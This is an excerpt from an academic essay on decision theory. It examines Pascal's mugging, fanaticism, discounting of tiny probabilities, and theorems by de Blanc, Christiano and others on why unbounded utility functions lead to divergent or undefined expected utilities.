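Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known example in *Pascal’s Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, and each additional arrow means repeating the operation before it:

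- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it
- 3↑↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3)

The stranger's story is complicated. Our world would have to be a simulation, the computer running it would have to cope with programs of any finite size, and the stranger would have to be in touch with its operator. The universal prior therefore gives the story a very low probability. The trouble is that the number of victims adds almost nothing to the description. If the powers take *c* bits to describe and the number *N* takes *K*(*N*) bits, the expected number of deaths is about

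$$N\cdot 2^{-(c+K(N))}$$

In this table the powers take 1,000 bits and the numbers take between 10 and 14. All of these lengths are invented.

| Victims | Bits for the number | Prior of the whole story | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 | 10 | 9 × 10^-305 | 2 × 10^-303 |
| 3↑↑3 | 12 | 2 × 10^-305 | 2 × 10^-292 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 14 | 6 × 10^-306 | a number with more digits than the universe has atoms |

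Each extra arrow adds two bits to the description here, which divides the prior by four but multiplies the number of victims by hundreds of billions the first time and by an incomprehensible amount the second. A harsher penalty on long descriptions wouldn't help, because the largest number that a program of *n* bits can print grows faster with *n* than any function a computer can calculate. It therefore eventually exceeds every computable penalty that depends on length alone.

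Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. He worried about an AI that calculated expected utilities this way and had no sense of absurdity to stop it.

Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) uses neither the universal prior nor the simulation. In his dialogue, a mugger meets Blaise Pascal, whose utility is unbounded and who thinks 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000. The mugger claims to have magic powers, and Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion (10^16) chance that the mugger has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days in return for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal's expected gain is 10^18 × 10^-16 − 1 = 99 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

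Pascal had a better defence earlier in the conversation. He put the chance of getting back ten times the contents of his wallet at perhaps one in 1,000, but thought a 2,000-fold repayment much less likely, because the mugger probably didn't have that much money. The mugger gets round this by asking for a single probability that he will keep *any* promise, and only then making one. If Pascal's probability had fallen fast enough as the promises grew, no promise would have been worth the wallet. LessWrong's entry on the puzzle describes Robin Hanson's proposed leverage penalty, which would build such a fall into the prior.

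### Acting as if the universe allows vast value

The problem can also arise without a mugger, in a choice between charities. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) describes a donor with $2,000. One charity would spend the money on bednets and certainly save someone from dying of malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a finite supply of energy could power an endless computation if the computer hibernated from time to time and the universe had the right structure. The universe probably doesn't have that structure, but if it does, and the donation makes the difference, the research could lead to infinitely many blissful simulated lives.

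The problem arises even with a finite number of lives. If the chance of success is one in 10^100 and the prize is 10^110 lives, the research saves 10 billion lives in expectation, while the bednets save one. Doubts about computationalism hardly change this comparison. If the donor thinks there is only a 30% chance that simulated lives matter, the expected value of the research falls to 3 billion lives.

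An agent can therefore act on a theory of physics that it doesn't believe. Suppose it is almost certain that the future can contain at most 10^50 lives, but assigns a probability of 10^-20 to a theory that allows 10^100. One project would raise the chance of achieving the smaller future by one percentage point, a gain of 10^48 expected lives. Another would achieve nothing unless the unlikely theory is true, in which case it would raise the chance of achieving the larger future by one in a billion. Its expected gain is 10^-20 × 10^-9 × 10^100 = 10^71 lives, so the agent chooses it. More evidence against the theory would make no difference unless it lowered the theory's probability by a factor of 10^23, and even then a less likely theory with larger stakes might determine the choice.

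Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, suggest that the best way to pursue an infinite payoff is probably to do whatever best helps our descendants survive and flourish, since a flourishing civilisation would be well placed to find such a payoff if one exists. But the reasons for acting would still be strange. The main reason not to smoke, for instance, would be to live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value, and avoiding the misery of lung cancer would be only a minor reason.

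Pursuing an infinite payoff might eventually mean giving up large finite ones. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are very confident, but not certain, that an infinite payoff is impossible. They can spend their resources on building a utopia or on looking for a way round the limits. If they care above all about infinite payoffs, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, even as they become steadily surer that it is hopeless.

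Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020) reaches a similar result from an ordinary case in which a stranger in a pub asks for a pint. The argument relies only on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that everyday actions affect all of it.

### The case for fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that any sure good, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently large finite good. Almost everyone finds it repellent at first, but Beckstead and Thomas show how reasonable steps lead to it. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and with each further offer he multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

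| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 × 10^-22 |

Each trade looks excellent, since it offers ten times as much life for a 0.1% relative fall in the probability of getting it. After 50,000 trades, you will almost certainly die that night.

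Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory about the value of gambles must have one of three features:

- **Recklessness**, their name for fanaticism: for any finite payoff and any probability above zero, some larger finite payoff with that probability is better than the first payoff for certain.
- **Timidity**: in some cases, a slight fall in the probability of a payoff outweighs any increase in its size, however strictly one defines "slight".
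- **Non-transitivity**: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, the devil can keep offering attractive trades until the probability is as low as he likes. By transitivity, the last ticket is then better than the first. The proof doesn't rely on multiplying probabilities by utilities, so a critic who rejects expected utility still has to choose from the same list of options.

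Timidity requires us to turn down only one of the devil's trades, but it has less obvious drawbacks. Suppose we have a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. We then change the rescue so that, if it succeeds, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. That is surely an improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and takes one off the smaller, so the second change makes them 100,000 and 998. After 1,000 changes, we have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise save nobody. Timid theories can imply that this is no better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000, and anyone who accepts that must say which of the 1,000 changes wasn't an improvement.

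Wilkinson adds that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than a safe one. These findings weaken the objection that fanaticism feels wrong, but they don't remove it, because someone who has read the table above and still refuses the last ticket isn't overlooking the odds.

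### Lives that nobody can affect

A further argument of Beckstead and Thomas's concerns people in distant galaxies, and Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, gives a version that is simple enough to work through with small numbers. Suppose we can create one happy life for certain or take a 40% chance of creating three. We are also unsure how many happy people live in a galaxy we can't reach, and our uncertainty about them happens to line up with the gamble:

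| | 40% | 30% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives in the distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe option plus distant lives | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gamble plus distant lives | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Once we count the distant lives, the gamble has a 40% chance of a total of three lives, against 30% for the safe option. It has a 70% chance of at least two, against 60%, and both options guarantee at least one. The gamble is therefore better by stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Even people who reject much of standard decision theory usually accept this principle. If the distant lives shouldn't affect our choice, the gamble must also be better without them. With 1,000,001 columns, the same construction shows that a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001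 lives is better than one life for certain, and adding more columns extends the result to any smaller probability.

Wilkinson's strongest argument doesn't need the value of distant lives to be correlated with the gamble's outcome. Suppose fanaticism is false, so that some sure good is at least as good as a tiny chance of any prize, however large. Drawing on work by Christian Tarsney, Wilkinson shows that the gamble can still be better while we are uncertain how well life went somewhere else, such as the ancient Indus Valley. If that uncertainty includes substantial chances of extremely good and extremely bad histories, the gamble combined with the unknown past stochastically dominates the sure good combined with the same unknown past.

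Now suppose that archaeologists could discover exactly what happened. A fixed amount of past happiness shouldn't change the ranking of our options, so whatever they discovered, a person who rejects fanaticism would conclude that the gamble is no better than the sure good. She would know this in advance, yet she would have to judge the gamble better until she had done years of research. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

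Russell objects that the general principles behind both arguments contradict fanaticism, or even contradict themselves. The first argument relies on the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. In lottery W, we flip a coin until it lands heads and create two lives if that happens on the first flip, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is better than both X and Y, so by the principle, a copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

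But we can run both X and Y with one extra coin flip. If the coin lands heads, X gives one life and Y gives twice the result of W, minus one. If it lands tails, we swap the payoffs. Both lotteries still have the right probabilities, and together they always give exactly twice the result of W. Two copies of W would therefore have to be better than something that always gives as many lives as they do, which is impossible. So if only the number of happy lives matters, either the principle or stochastic dominance is false.

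Wilkinson's argument assumes that if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. Fanaticism conflicts with this assumption because it implies that some gambles are better than every one of their possible results. Take two independent gambles of this kind, where the second has slightly better prizes. The second is better by stochastic dominance. But once we learned the second gamble's result, whatever it was, we would prefer the first gamble, still unplayed. Wilkinson's premises are therefore inconsistent with one another.

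Both arguments still work in weaker forms. The argument in the table requires the principle about distant lives only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the principle doesn't lead to a contradiction when restricted to those gambles. Russell doubts that anyone has a good reason to believe the principle for finite gambles that isn't also a reason to believe it for infinite ones. That is a fair challenge, but mathematicians often find that a rule for finite sums fails for infinite ones, and they keep using it for finite sums.

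Russell also shows that a cap on how good things can be may just move the fanaticism from goods to harms. Let the utility of *n* happy lives be −2^(−*n*), which rises from −1 towards 0 without reaching it. Adding the same known number of distant lives to every option leaves their ranking unchanged, so ancient history can't affect our choices. But if each miserable life counts as −1 in *n*, the formula gives −2 for one miserable life, −4 for two and about −1 million for 20. An agent with this utility function would accept one miserable life for certain to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of 20. Russell proves that, under several further assumptions, any theory that ignores ancient history in this way must be fanatical about either goods or harms.

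Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. The strength of the reductio depends on which principles a person finds hardest to give up. Expected-utility maximisers with unbounded utility face an awkward choice, but others do too.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The oldest reply comes from the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed in a letter of 1714 that we treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends the idea, named it Nicolausian discounting. Pascal could then refuse to hand over his wallet, and the donor could buy bednets, without anyone having to cap the value of lives.

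Any threshold needs a justification, and Kaj Sotala looked for one in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015). Sotala argues that expected utility makes sense because good bets pay off in the long run, so we can ignore a bet that we could never repeat often enough for it to be likely to pay off. Suppose someone offers deals that each have a 10^-21 chance of creating 10^100 happy lives. A person who accepted one every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals, with a 99.9999999998% chance that none paid off. Sotala's first rule is to ignore a probability if we should expect fewer than one success over a lifetime of such deals.

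The result depends on whose deals we count. If each deal has a one in 10^15 chance of success, a person who makes one every second for 60 years has about a two-in-a-million chance of ever succeeding. If eight billion people do the same, they can expect about 15,000 successes in total. Sotala asks whether to use the lifetime of a person or of the species, but leaves the question open.

Sotala also concedes that the first rule is too lax, because it implies that people shouldn't wear seat belts. A commenter replied that choosing a lower threshold just to get the right answer about seat belts defines the problem away. The commenter also pointed out that behaviour would change abruptly at the threshold. Someone who expects to live for 80 years would ignore a catastrophe that happens every 80.01 years, but devote her life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years.

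Another commenter offered a better reason for having a threshold. Taking precautions against everyday risks will probably leave you better off over a lifetime, whereas a policy of paying muggers will almost certainly never benefit you. We could therefore choose the threshold that gives the best median result. This explains the difference between wearing seat belts and paying muggers without appealing to intuition. But the median doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are, so a policy with a 40% chance of ruin can have an excellent median.

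The most serious difficulty with ignoring tiny probabilities is that an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. Suppose that an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. Someone who ignores one-in-a-million risks will ignore every disease, although her chance of getting at least one is about 63% if the risks are independent. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about an offer of an even chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any reasonable threshold, and a person who ignored them all would think the offer worthless.

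Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair, which they call tail discounting. For each outcome, we ask how probable it is that things turn out *at least that well*, or at least that badly, rather than how probable that exact outcome is. If the answer is below the threshold, we use the outcome only to break ties. A million diseases of similar severity then count together, as they should. They still reject the view because it implies that creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by a few trillionths of a percent.

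Fanaticism also returns in a limited form just above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001 and utility is unbounded, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize is still better than any sure good. And many of the strange hypotheses in this debate are far above the threshold for the people who take them seriously. Wyeth, for example, gave a probability of about 33% to the hypothesis that every program runs somewhere. The threshold would exclude consequences of that hypothesis only if our chance of affecting them was tiny.

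Discounting tiny probabilities doesn't rule out all reasoning about huge stakes either. In *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that it doesn't undermine longtermism, the view that the most important effects of our actions are on the distant future, though a summary of the paper notes that some people hope it will. Ignoring probabilities below a threshold can protect us from Pascal's muggers, but it doesn't affect arguments that rely on small probabilities above the threshold.

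### Whether remote possibilities cancel

Some people think we can ignore the mugger without dismissing any probability, however small, because each remote possibility is offset by an opposite one. For example, he might kill the people only if we *do* pay. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that typing a particular row of letters might cause immense suffering outside our simulation. We type it anyway, since it might equally well prevent such suffering.

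This is a good answer when nothing we know favours one possibility over the other, but the mugger's words do seem to favour one. Another commenter replied that the mugger *said* he would kill the people if we refused, and that people do what they say more often than chance would predict. Others doubted that this applies to beings from outside the simulation, or to anyone with such an obvious motive to lie.

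The number is so large that it is very hard for the two possibilities to cancel out. Suppose the probability that refusing leads to the deaths is 10^-30, and the probability that paying leads to them is lower by one part in a billion. The difference is 10^-39, and 10^-39 of 3↑↑↑↑3 people is still an unimaginable number. Finite stakes like these cancel only if the probabilities match exactly, a point Yudkowsky made in 2007 in contrast to Pascal's original wager about God. Critics of that wager can imagine a rival god who rewards only atheists, and argue that one infinite reward cancels the other even if the gods aren't equally probable.

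They might also differ in the other direction. A being that could simulate 3↑↑↑↑3 people has little use for five dollars, so perhaps the demand is a test that we pass by refusing. Or perhaps donating to a malaria charity is more likely to save 3↑↑↑↑3 lives than paying the mugger, because a child it saves might grow up to discover new physics. Either possibility would be a reason not to pay the mugger. But the agent would still be choosing based on a tiny difference between two absurdly improbable stories, and would have to change its mind whenever it thought of a third story that gave the other choice higher expected utility.

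As an agent considers ever less likely stories with ever larger stakes, the expected utility it calculates may keep swinging between hugely positive and hugely negative without settling. According to LessWrong's entry, Peter de Blanc proved that under certain conditions an agent with unbounded utility can't assign any expected utility to its actions.

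## Expected utilities that have no value

Under Peter de Blanc's assumptions, expected utilities are undefined, so an agent cannot use them to decide anything, even whether to take an umbrella. For a theory meant to be a complete guide to action, this is a worse problem than Pascal's mugger, where the agent gets a foolish answer and hands over its wallet. De Blanc's result is the third branch of premise 5.

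### Infinite and undefined sums

Suppose that a gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and, in general, a 2^-*n* chance of 2^*n* units. Each possibility adds 2^-*n* × 2^*n* = 1 to the expected utility, so

$$EU=1+1+1+\ldots=+\infty$$

Philosophers call this the St Petersburg gamble. Its infinite expected utility ranks it above any finite prize, but the formula can't rank it against other gambles with infinite expected utility. The expected utility is still +∞ if every prize is doubled, or if there is only a one-in-a-million chance of playing.

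Turning every second prize into a loss gives the alternating series from the first section, 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. The total depends on the order in which the outcomes are counted, but the possible outcomes of an action come in no particular order. Counting two gains for each loss gives 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which grows without limit, and counting two losses for each gain gives a total that falls without limit, though both orders eventually include every outcome. Averaging the original series' running totals of 1 and 0 to get 1/2 therefore relies on an arbitrary choice of order.

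The usual definition, which *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) sets out, avoids the question of order by adding up the gains and the losses separately:

$$E[X]=E[X^+]-E[X^-]$$

Here *X*⁺ is the gain and *X*⁻ is the size of the loss, each counted as zero if there is none. If only one of them has an infinite expectation, the expectation of *X* is +∞ or −∞. If both do, the expectation of *X* is undefined, and the agent can't tell whether the gamble is better than nothing.

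Infinite expectations may be curable. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones, and gives the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … the infinite value ω. Many gambles that the standard theory lumps together then have different values:

| Gamble | Standard expectation | Ord's value |
|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg | +∞ | ω |
| St Petersburg with every prize doubled | +∞ | 2ω |
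| St Petersburg plus one extra unit | +∞ | about ω + 1 |
| One-in-a-million chance of St Petersburg | +∞ | ω/1,000,000 |
| A gamble whose outcomes contribute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … | undefined | either ω/2 + 1/2 or −ω/2 |

The last gamble has two candidate values because constructing the hyperreals involves an arbitrary choice. In this case, the choice is whether the odd or the even positions in a sequence count for more. No finite description can settle that choice for every sequence. Ord accepts that it is indeterminate whether this sum is greater than zero.

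Even ω is an odd price for the St Petersburg gamble. Every possible payout is finite, so a sure prize worth ω would be better than anything the gamble can actually pay, and ought therefore to be better than the gamble. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, use this reasoning to show that no value is a fair price. A sure prize is too little if it is no better than some finite amount, and too much if it is better than every finite amount. Ord's numbers can still rank gambles against one another, and to that extent they weaken the case for bounding utility. They help much less with undefined sums, the kind de Blanc's agents face.

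### De Blanc's theorems

In de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), an agent feeds whole numbers into an unknown environment, which returns whole numbers. The agent has seen the results for finitely many inputs and wants the expected utility of a new one. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far.
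- Each of these functions has a positive probability. Nobody need be able to compute the probabilities, but there must be a computable way of getting from a function's program to a positive number that its probability never falls below.
- The size of the utility, ignoring its sign, is never less than some computable function that grows without limit.

The series for the expected utility of any new input therefore does not converge. Every unbounded computable utility function satisfies the third assumption, and for bounded ones the series always converges. So under the other two assumptions, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The universal prior satisfies the second assumption, because 2^(−L) is easy to calculate for a program of length L.

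De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to agents that go on acting and observing for ever, as AIXI does. The prior again gives every computable environment a positive probability with a computable minimum. Utility now depends on the agent's whole infinite sequence of perceptions. De Blanc calls it computably unbounded from above if a program can read the beginnings of such sequences and guarantee, for some of them, a minimum utility however the sequence continues, with no limit on how high these guaranteed minimums go. The utility function itself needn't be computable. For every policy the agent could follow:

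| Utility function | Expected utility of the policy |
|---|---|
| Computably unbounded from above | +∞ or undefined |
| Computably unbounded from below | −∞ or undefined |
| Computably unbounded in both directions | undefined |

The proofs depend on how fast the outputs of short programs can grow. Let *B*(*n*) be the largest number that any program of at most *n* bits prints before stopping. For any computable function *f*, a program can calculate and print *f*(*n*) + 1 using a fixed number of bits for the instructions and a few more to write down *n*. If the instructions take 500 bits and *n* is 1,000, which is 10 binary digits, the program has roughly 510 bits. That is fewer than 1,000, so *B*(1,000) is at least *f*(1,000) + 1. The same holds for every larger *n*, so *B* eventually exceeds every computable function.

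The next step turns large numbers into large utilities. Start with the program that prints *B*(*n*), and add instructions to reproduce all the data so far, search for an outcome worth at least *B*(*n*) and then produce it. The additions take some fixed number of bits, *d*, whatever *n* is. The result is a hypothesis that fits the evidence, has a weight of at least 2^-(*n*+*d*) and adds at least

$$\frac{B(n)}{2^{\,n+d}}$$

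to the expected utility. Since 2^(*n*+*d*) is a computable function of *n*, *B*(*n*) is larger than it for every large enough *n*. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore add more than 1 each, and no sum with infinitely many such terms can converge. If the utility function is also unbounded below, the same construction produces infinitely many losses larger than 1, so the gains and the losses are both infinite. De Blanc numbers the programs instead of measuring their lengths, but the idea is the same. More evidence is no help, because these hypotheses predict everything the agent has seen and updating can only make them more probable.

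So the problem arises even without a mugger. The agent's prior already assigns some probability to infinitely many scenarios like the mugger's, and these enter the expected utility calculation for every option. The resulting sums are undefined, and including the value of staying dry doesn't change that.

De Blanc says the most questionable assumption in the 2009 paper is that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions. He compares this to supposing that people care about their perceptions of family and friends, not about the family and friends themselves. His theorem doesn't cover agents that care about the world outside their perceptions. He says that whether such an agent's expected utility converges will depend on its utility function.

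For at least one popular utility function, it doesn't converge. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a short unfinished note, considers an agent who values happy lives in proportion to their number, including lives that a computer simulates. The note describes a universe whose program contains a complete list of the agent's observations so far. After producing those, the program simulates *m*↑↑↑*m* long, happy lives, for some whole number *m*. The list and instructions take a huge but fixed number of bits, *C*, and *m* takes about log₂ *m* more, so the weight is about 2^-*C*/*m*. The expected number of lives from all such universes is then

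$$2^{-C}\sum_{m}\frac{m\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow m}{m}$$

which is infinite for every decision, however large *C* is. The agent never perceives these lives, so the doubt about perceptions doesn't apply.

Comparing the differences between options, rather than their totals, solves only part of the problem. If the lives appear whether or not the agent takes the umbrella, they cancel out, and Ord's theory can make this precise. But a little extra code makes the lives depend on the decision. In some universes *m*↑↑↑*m* people live happily only if the agent takes the umbrella, and in others only if the agent leaves it at home. The extra code has a fixed length, so both groups of universes have infinite expected value. The difference between the options is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

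De Blanc lists some other ways to avoid undefined expected utilities. The agent could assign zero probability to some computable environments, which means abandoning the universal prior. It could also have an uncomputable utility function, such as one that equals the description length of everything it perceives. This function is unbounded, but its expectation can be finite. In de Blanc's example of a suitable prior, the *i*-th program on a list has a weight of 2^-*i*. Describing what that program produces takes only about log₂ *i* bits plus a constant, so the utilities grow far more slowly than the weights shrink. An agent with this utility function would want to look at random noise, so the function isn't much use as a model of anyone's values. De Blanc says that bounding utility is perhaps the simplest approach.

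His theorems are therefore evidence against premises 1 and 3 only when those premises are combined with unbounded utility. The theorems don't depend on computationalism, although the note about happy simulated lives does. They also don't show that the expected utility formula is at fault, since it converges with a different utility function or a different prior.

### A contradiction without the universal prior

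One could hope to keep unbounded utility by choosing another prior. The St Petersburg gamble has been known for three centuries, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out, nobody derives a formal contradiction from it. It only seems absurd to pay millions to play. Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) does derive a contradiction, and it uses neither the universal prior nor the expected utility formula. It concerns preferences over lotteries and has three principles:

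- **Antisymmetry:** an agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- **Unbounded utilities:** there is a starting outcome and an endless series of better ones, each more than twice as good as the last. More exactly, the agent would always give up one outcome in the series for an even chance of the next one and otherwise the starting outcome.
- **Dominance:** if a lottery leads to other lotteries, and the agent replaces every one of them with something it prefers, it prefers the new lottery. This holds even if there are infinitely many replacements.

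Suppose that the outcomes are 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on happy lives, and that the agent prefers an even chance of three lives to one for certain, an even chance of nine to three for certain, and so on. It holds a lottery with the prizes in the first column:

| Prize | Probability | Replace it with a coin flip between | Average lives after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 lives | 1/2 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
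| 1 life | 1/4 | 0 and 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 lives | 1/8 | 0 and 9 | 4.5 |
| 9 lives | 1/16 | 0 and 27 | 13.5 |
| … | … | … | … |

Every swap is an improvement, so by dominance the agent prefers the lottery with all the swaps to the original. In the new lottery, one life comes only from the first row, with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Three lives come only from the second row, with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and nine from the third, with probability 1/16. Every row gives no lives half the time, so the total probability of no lives is 1/2. These are the same probabilities as in the original lottery, so the agent prefers the lottery to itself, which antisymmetry forbids.

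The argument doesn't assume that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries, or even that its preferences are transitive. The principle most open to doubt is dominance for infinitely many replacements. Someone could say that all infinitely good lotteries are equal or incomparable. Christiano finds that unsatisfying, because the agent would then be indifferent to an extra dollar in every possible world.

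If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker principle is enough. It requires only that a mixture of lotteries which are all better than some outcome is itself better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Take utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. The contributions are

$$0.5,\;-0.75,\;1.125,\;-1.6875,\;2.53125,\;\ldots$$

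If we group the contributions in pairs from the start, the pairs sum to −0.25, −0.5625 and so on, all negative. The lottery is then a mixture of gambles that are each worse than nothing, so it is worse than nothing. If we instead set the first contribution aside and pair the rest, the pairs sum to 0.375, 0.84375 and so on, and the leftover 0.5 is also positive. By the same principle, the lottery is better than nothing. Christiano found it hard to think of a more fundamental principle to give up, though he later added that he could at least imagine doing without it.

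Russell and Isaacs show how giving up dominance can lead to a certain loss. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble that pays in dollars. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate but identical gamble and add $100. The trip to make the swap costs Lin $50, so it seems worth making. On the stranger's porch she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket, still undecided, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap. She would have refused whatever the stranger's ticket had won, since the winnings were bound to be finite. The trip was therefore certain to leave her with the ticket she already had and $50 less.

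This matters to premise 1 because defenders of expected utility use stories like Lin's to justify the finite version of the principle she violates. According to Russell and Isaacs, arguments based on these stories work just as well when a question has infinitely many possible answers. So anyone who accepts Lin's loss as harmless weakens one of the main reasons for maximising expected utility in ordinary cases.

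Several commenters on Christiano's post thought he asked too much of an agent by requiring it to have preferences over *every* lottery. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms combine only finitely many lotteries at a time, so an agent could have unbounded utility and refuse to consider any lottery whose expected utility doesn't converge. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes axioms that take this approach. They admit the St Petersburg gamble as a "second-class" option and exclude the version with alternating signs from the start.

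This position is consistent, and it blocks Christiano's proof. But an agent with the universal prior can't adopt it, because de Blanc's theorems imply that all the agent's options are among the lotteries it refuses to consider. The agent would need a prior under which probabilities fall fast enough as payoffs grow. Restricting each decision to finitely many outcomes also has a problem. Christiano gives the example of parents whose child might one day face any of infinitely many decisions. The parents' choices affect all of those decisions, so the parents already face infinitely many outcomes.

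Christiano's results therefore count against premise 1 when utility is unbounded and the agent must be able to rank every lottery. They do not bear on premises 2, 3 and 4. For someone committed to unbounded utility, the option he found most appealing was to stop representing uncertainty with probabilities, which would mean giving up much more than the expected utility formula.

### Putting a bound on utility

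If every utility lies between −1 and 1, the expected utility of any action does too, whatever the prior, so de Blanc's theorems do not apply. The bound also rules out Christiano's endless series of outcomes, because gains over the starting outcome that more than double at each step must eventually exceed any bound. Bounded utilities also fit the theory's foundations, since the proof in the first section used utilities from 0 to 1, and the axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage gave for expected utility imply that utility is bounded.

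Christiano doubts that this settles the matter, because a bound describes what someone wants. A person who wants twice as many lives twice as much can't change her mind just because the sums would then converge. One commenter replied that people can easily *say* "I have unbounded utility" without describing how they make decisions. This reply has some force, because if utility is meant to represent preferences among lotteries, and no consistent preferences over all lotteries fit her description, then she hasn't yet said what she would choose. But she may still be right that additional lives never matter less.

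The costs of a bound appear when things are already very good. Let the utility of *y* years of happy life be

$$U(y)=1-2^{-y/100{,}000{,}000}$$

so that the first 100 million years provide half of all the value there could be. Ten billion years leave only 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31, still to gain. Beckstead and Thomas describe two gambles on a fair coin. One gives 10^10 happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The other gives 10^80 happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If a second of misery is as bad as a second of happiness is good, the extra second costs about 2 × 10^-16 here, which is hundreds of trillions of times more than the extra years are worth. The agent turns down 10^80 years to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery.

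A bound on the total value of the world also makes our decisions depend on what happens in places we can't reach. If enough wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world is close to the bound, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty adds almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas find this implication implausible.

They also show that an agent near the bound may bet on conspiracy theories. In their example, a utopia has a well-documented history of happiness, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that an earlier generation invented the records to hide a terrible past. One policy would help everyone alive, but only if the records are true. Another would help a handful of people, but only if they are false. If the records are true, the world is so near the bound that helping everyone adds just 10^-15 to its utility. If they are false, the world is much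 further from the bound, and helping the handful adds 10^-6. The expected gain is therefore about 10^-15 from helping everyone and 10^-12 from helping the handful, so the agent acts on a theory it thinks is almost certainly wrong. Bounding utility was supposed to prevent improbable hypotheses from determining what we do, but in this case the bound is the reason one does.

A bound on utility stops the mugger only if it is low enough. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger a one in 10^16 chance of keeping any promise, and valued his wallet at one happy day. If Pascal's utility stops rising at 10^15 happy days, the best possible promise is worth a tenth of a day and he keeps the wallet. If it stops at 10^20, a large enough promise is worth 10,000 days and he hands the wallet over. The lower limit is severe for anyone who also counts other people's happiness. Eight billion happy people would reach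 it in about 342 years, after which further happiness would have no value. A curve that levels off gradually would be less abrupt, but to stop the mugger it would still have to make most of the far future nearly worthless.

An agent can value some outcomes infinitely more than others without bringing back the St Petersburg gamble. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, drops the continuity axiom but keeps a version of independence for infinite mixtures. The resulting preferences correspond to lists of bounded utilities, which the agent compares in order, using later numbers only to break ties. The first number might measure its chance of eternal life and the second the quality of a finite one. Such an agent never prefers a lottery to itself, but it would give up any finite life, however long and happy, for a one-in-a-trillion increase in its chance of living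 for ever.

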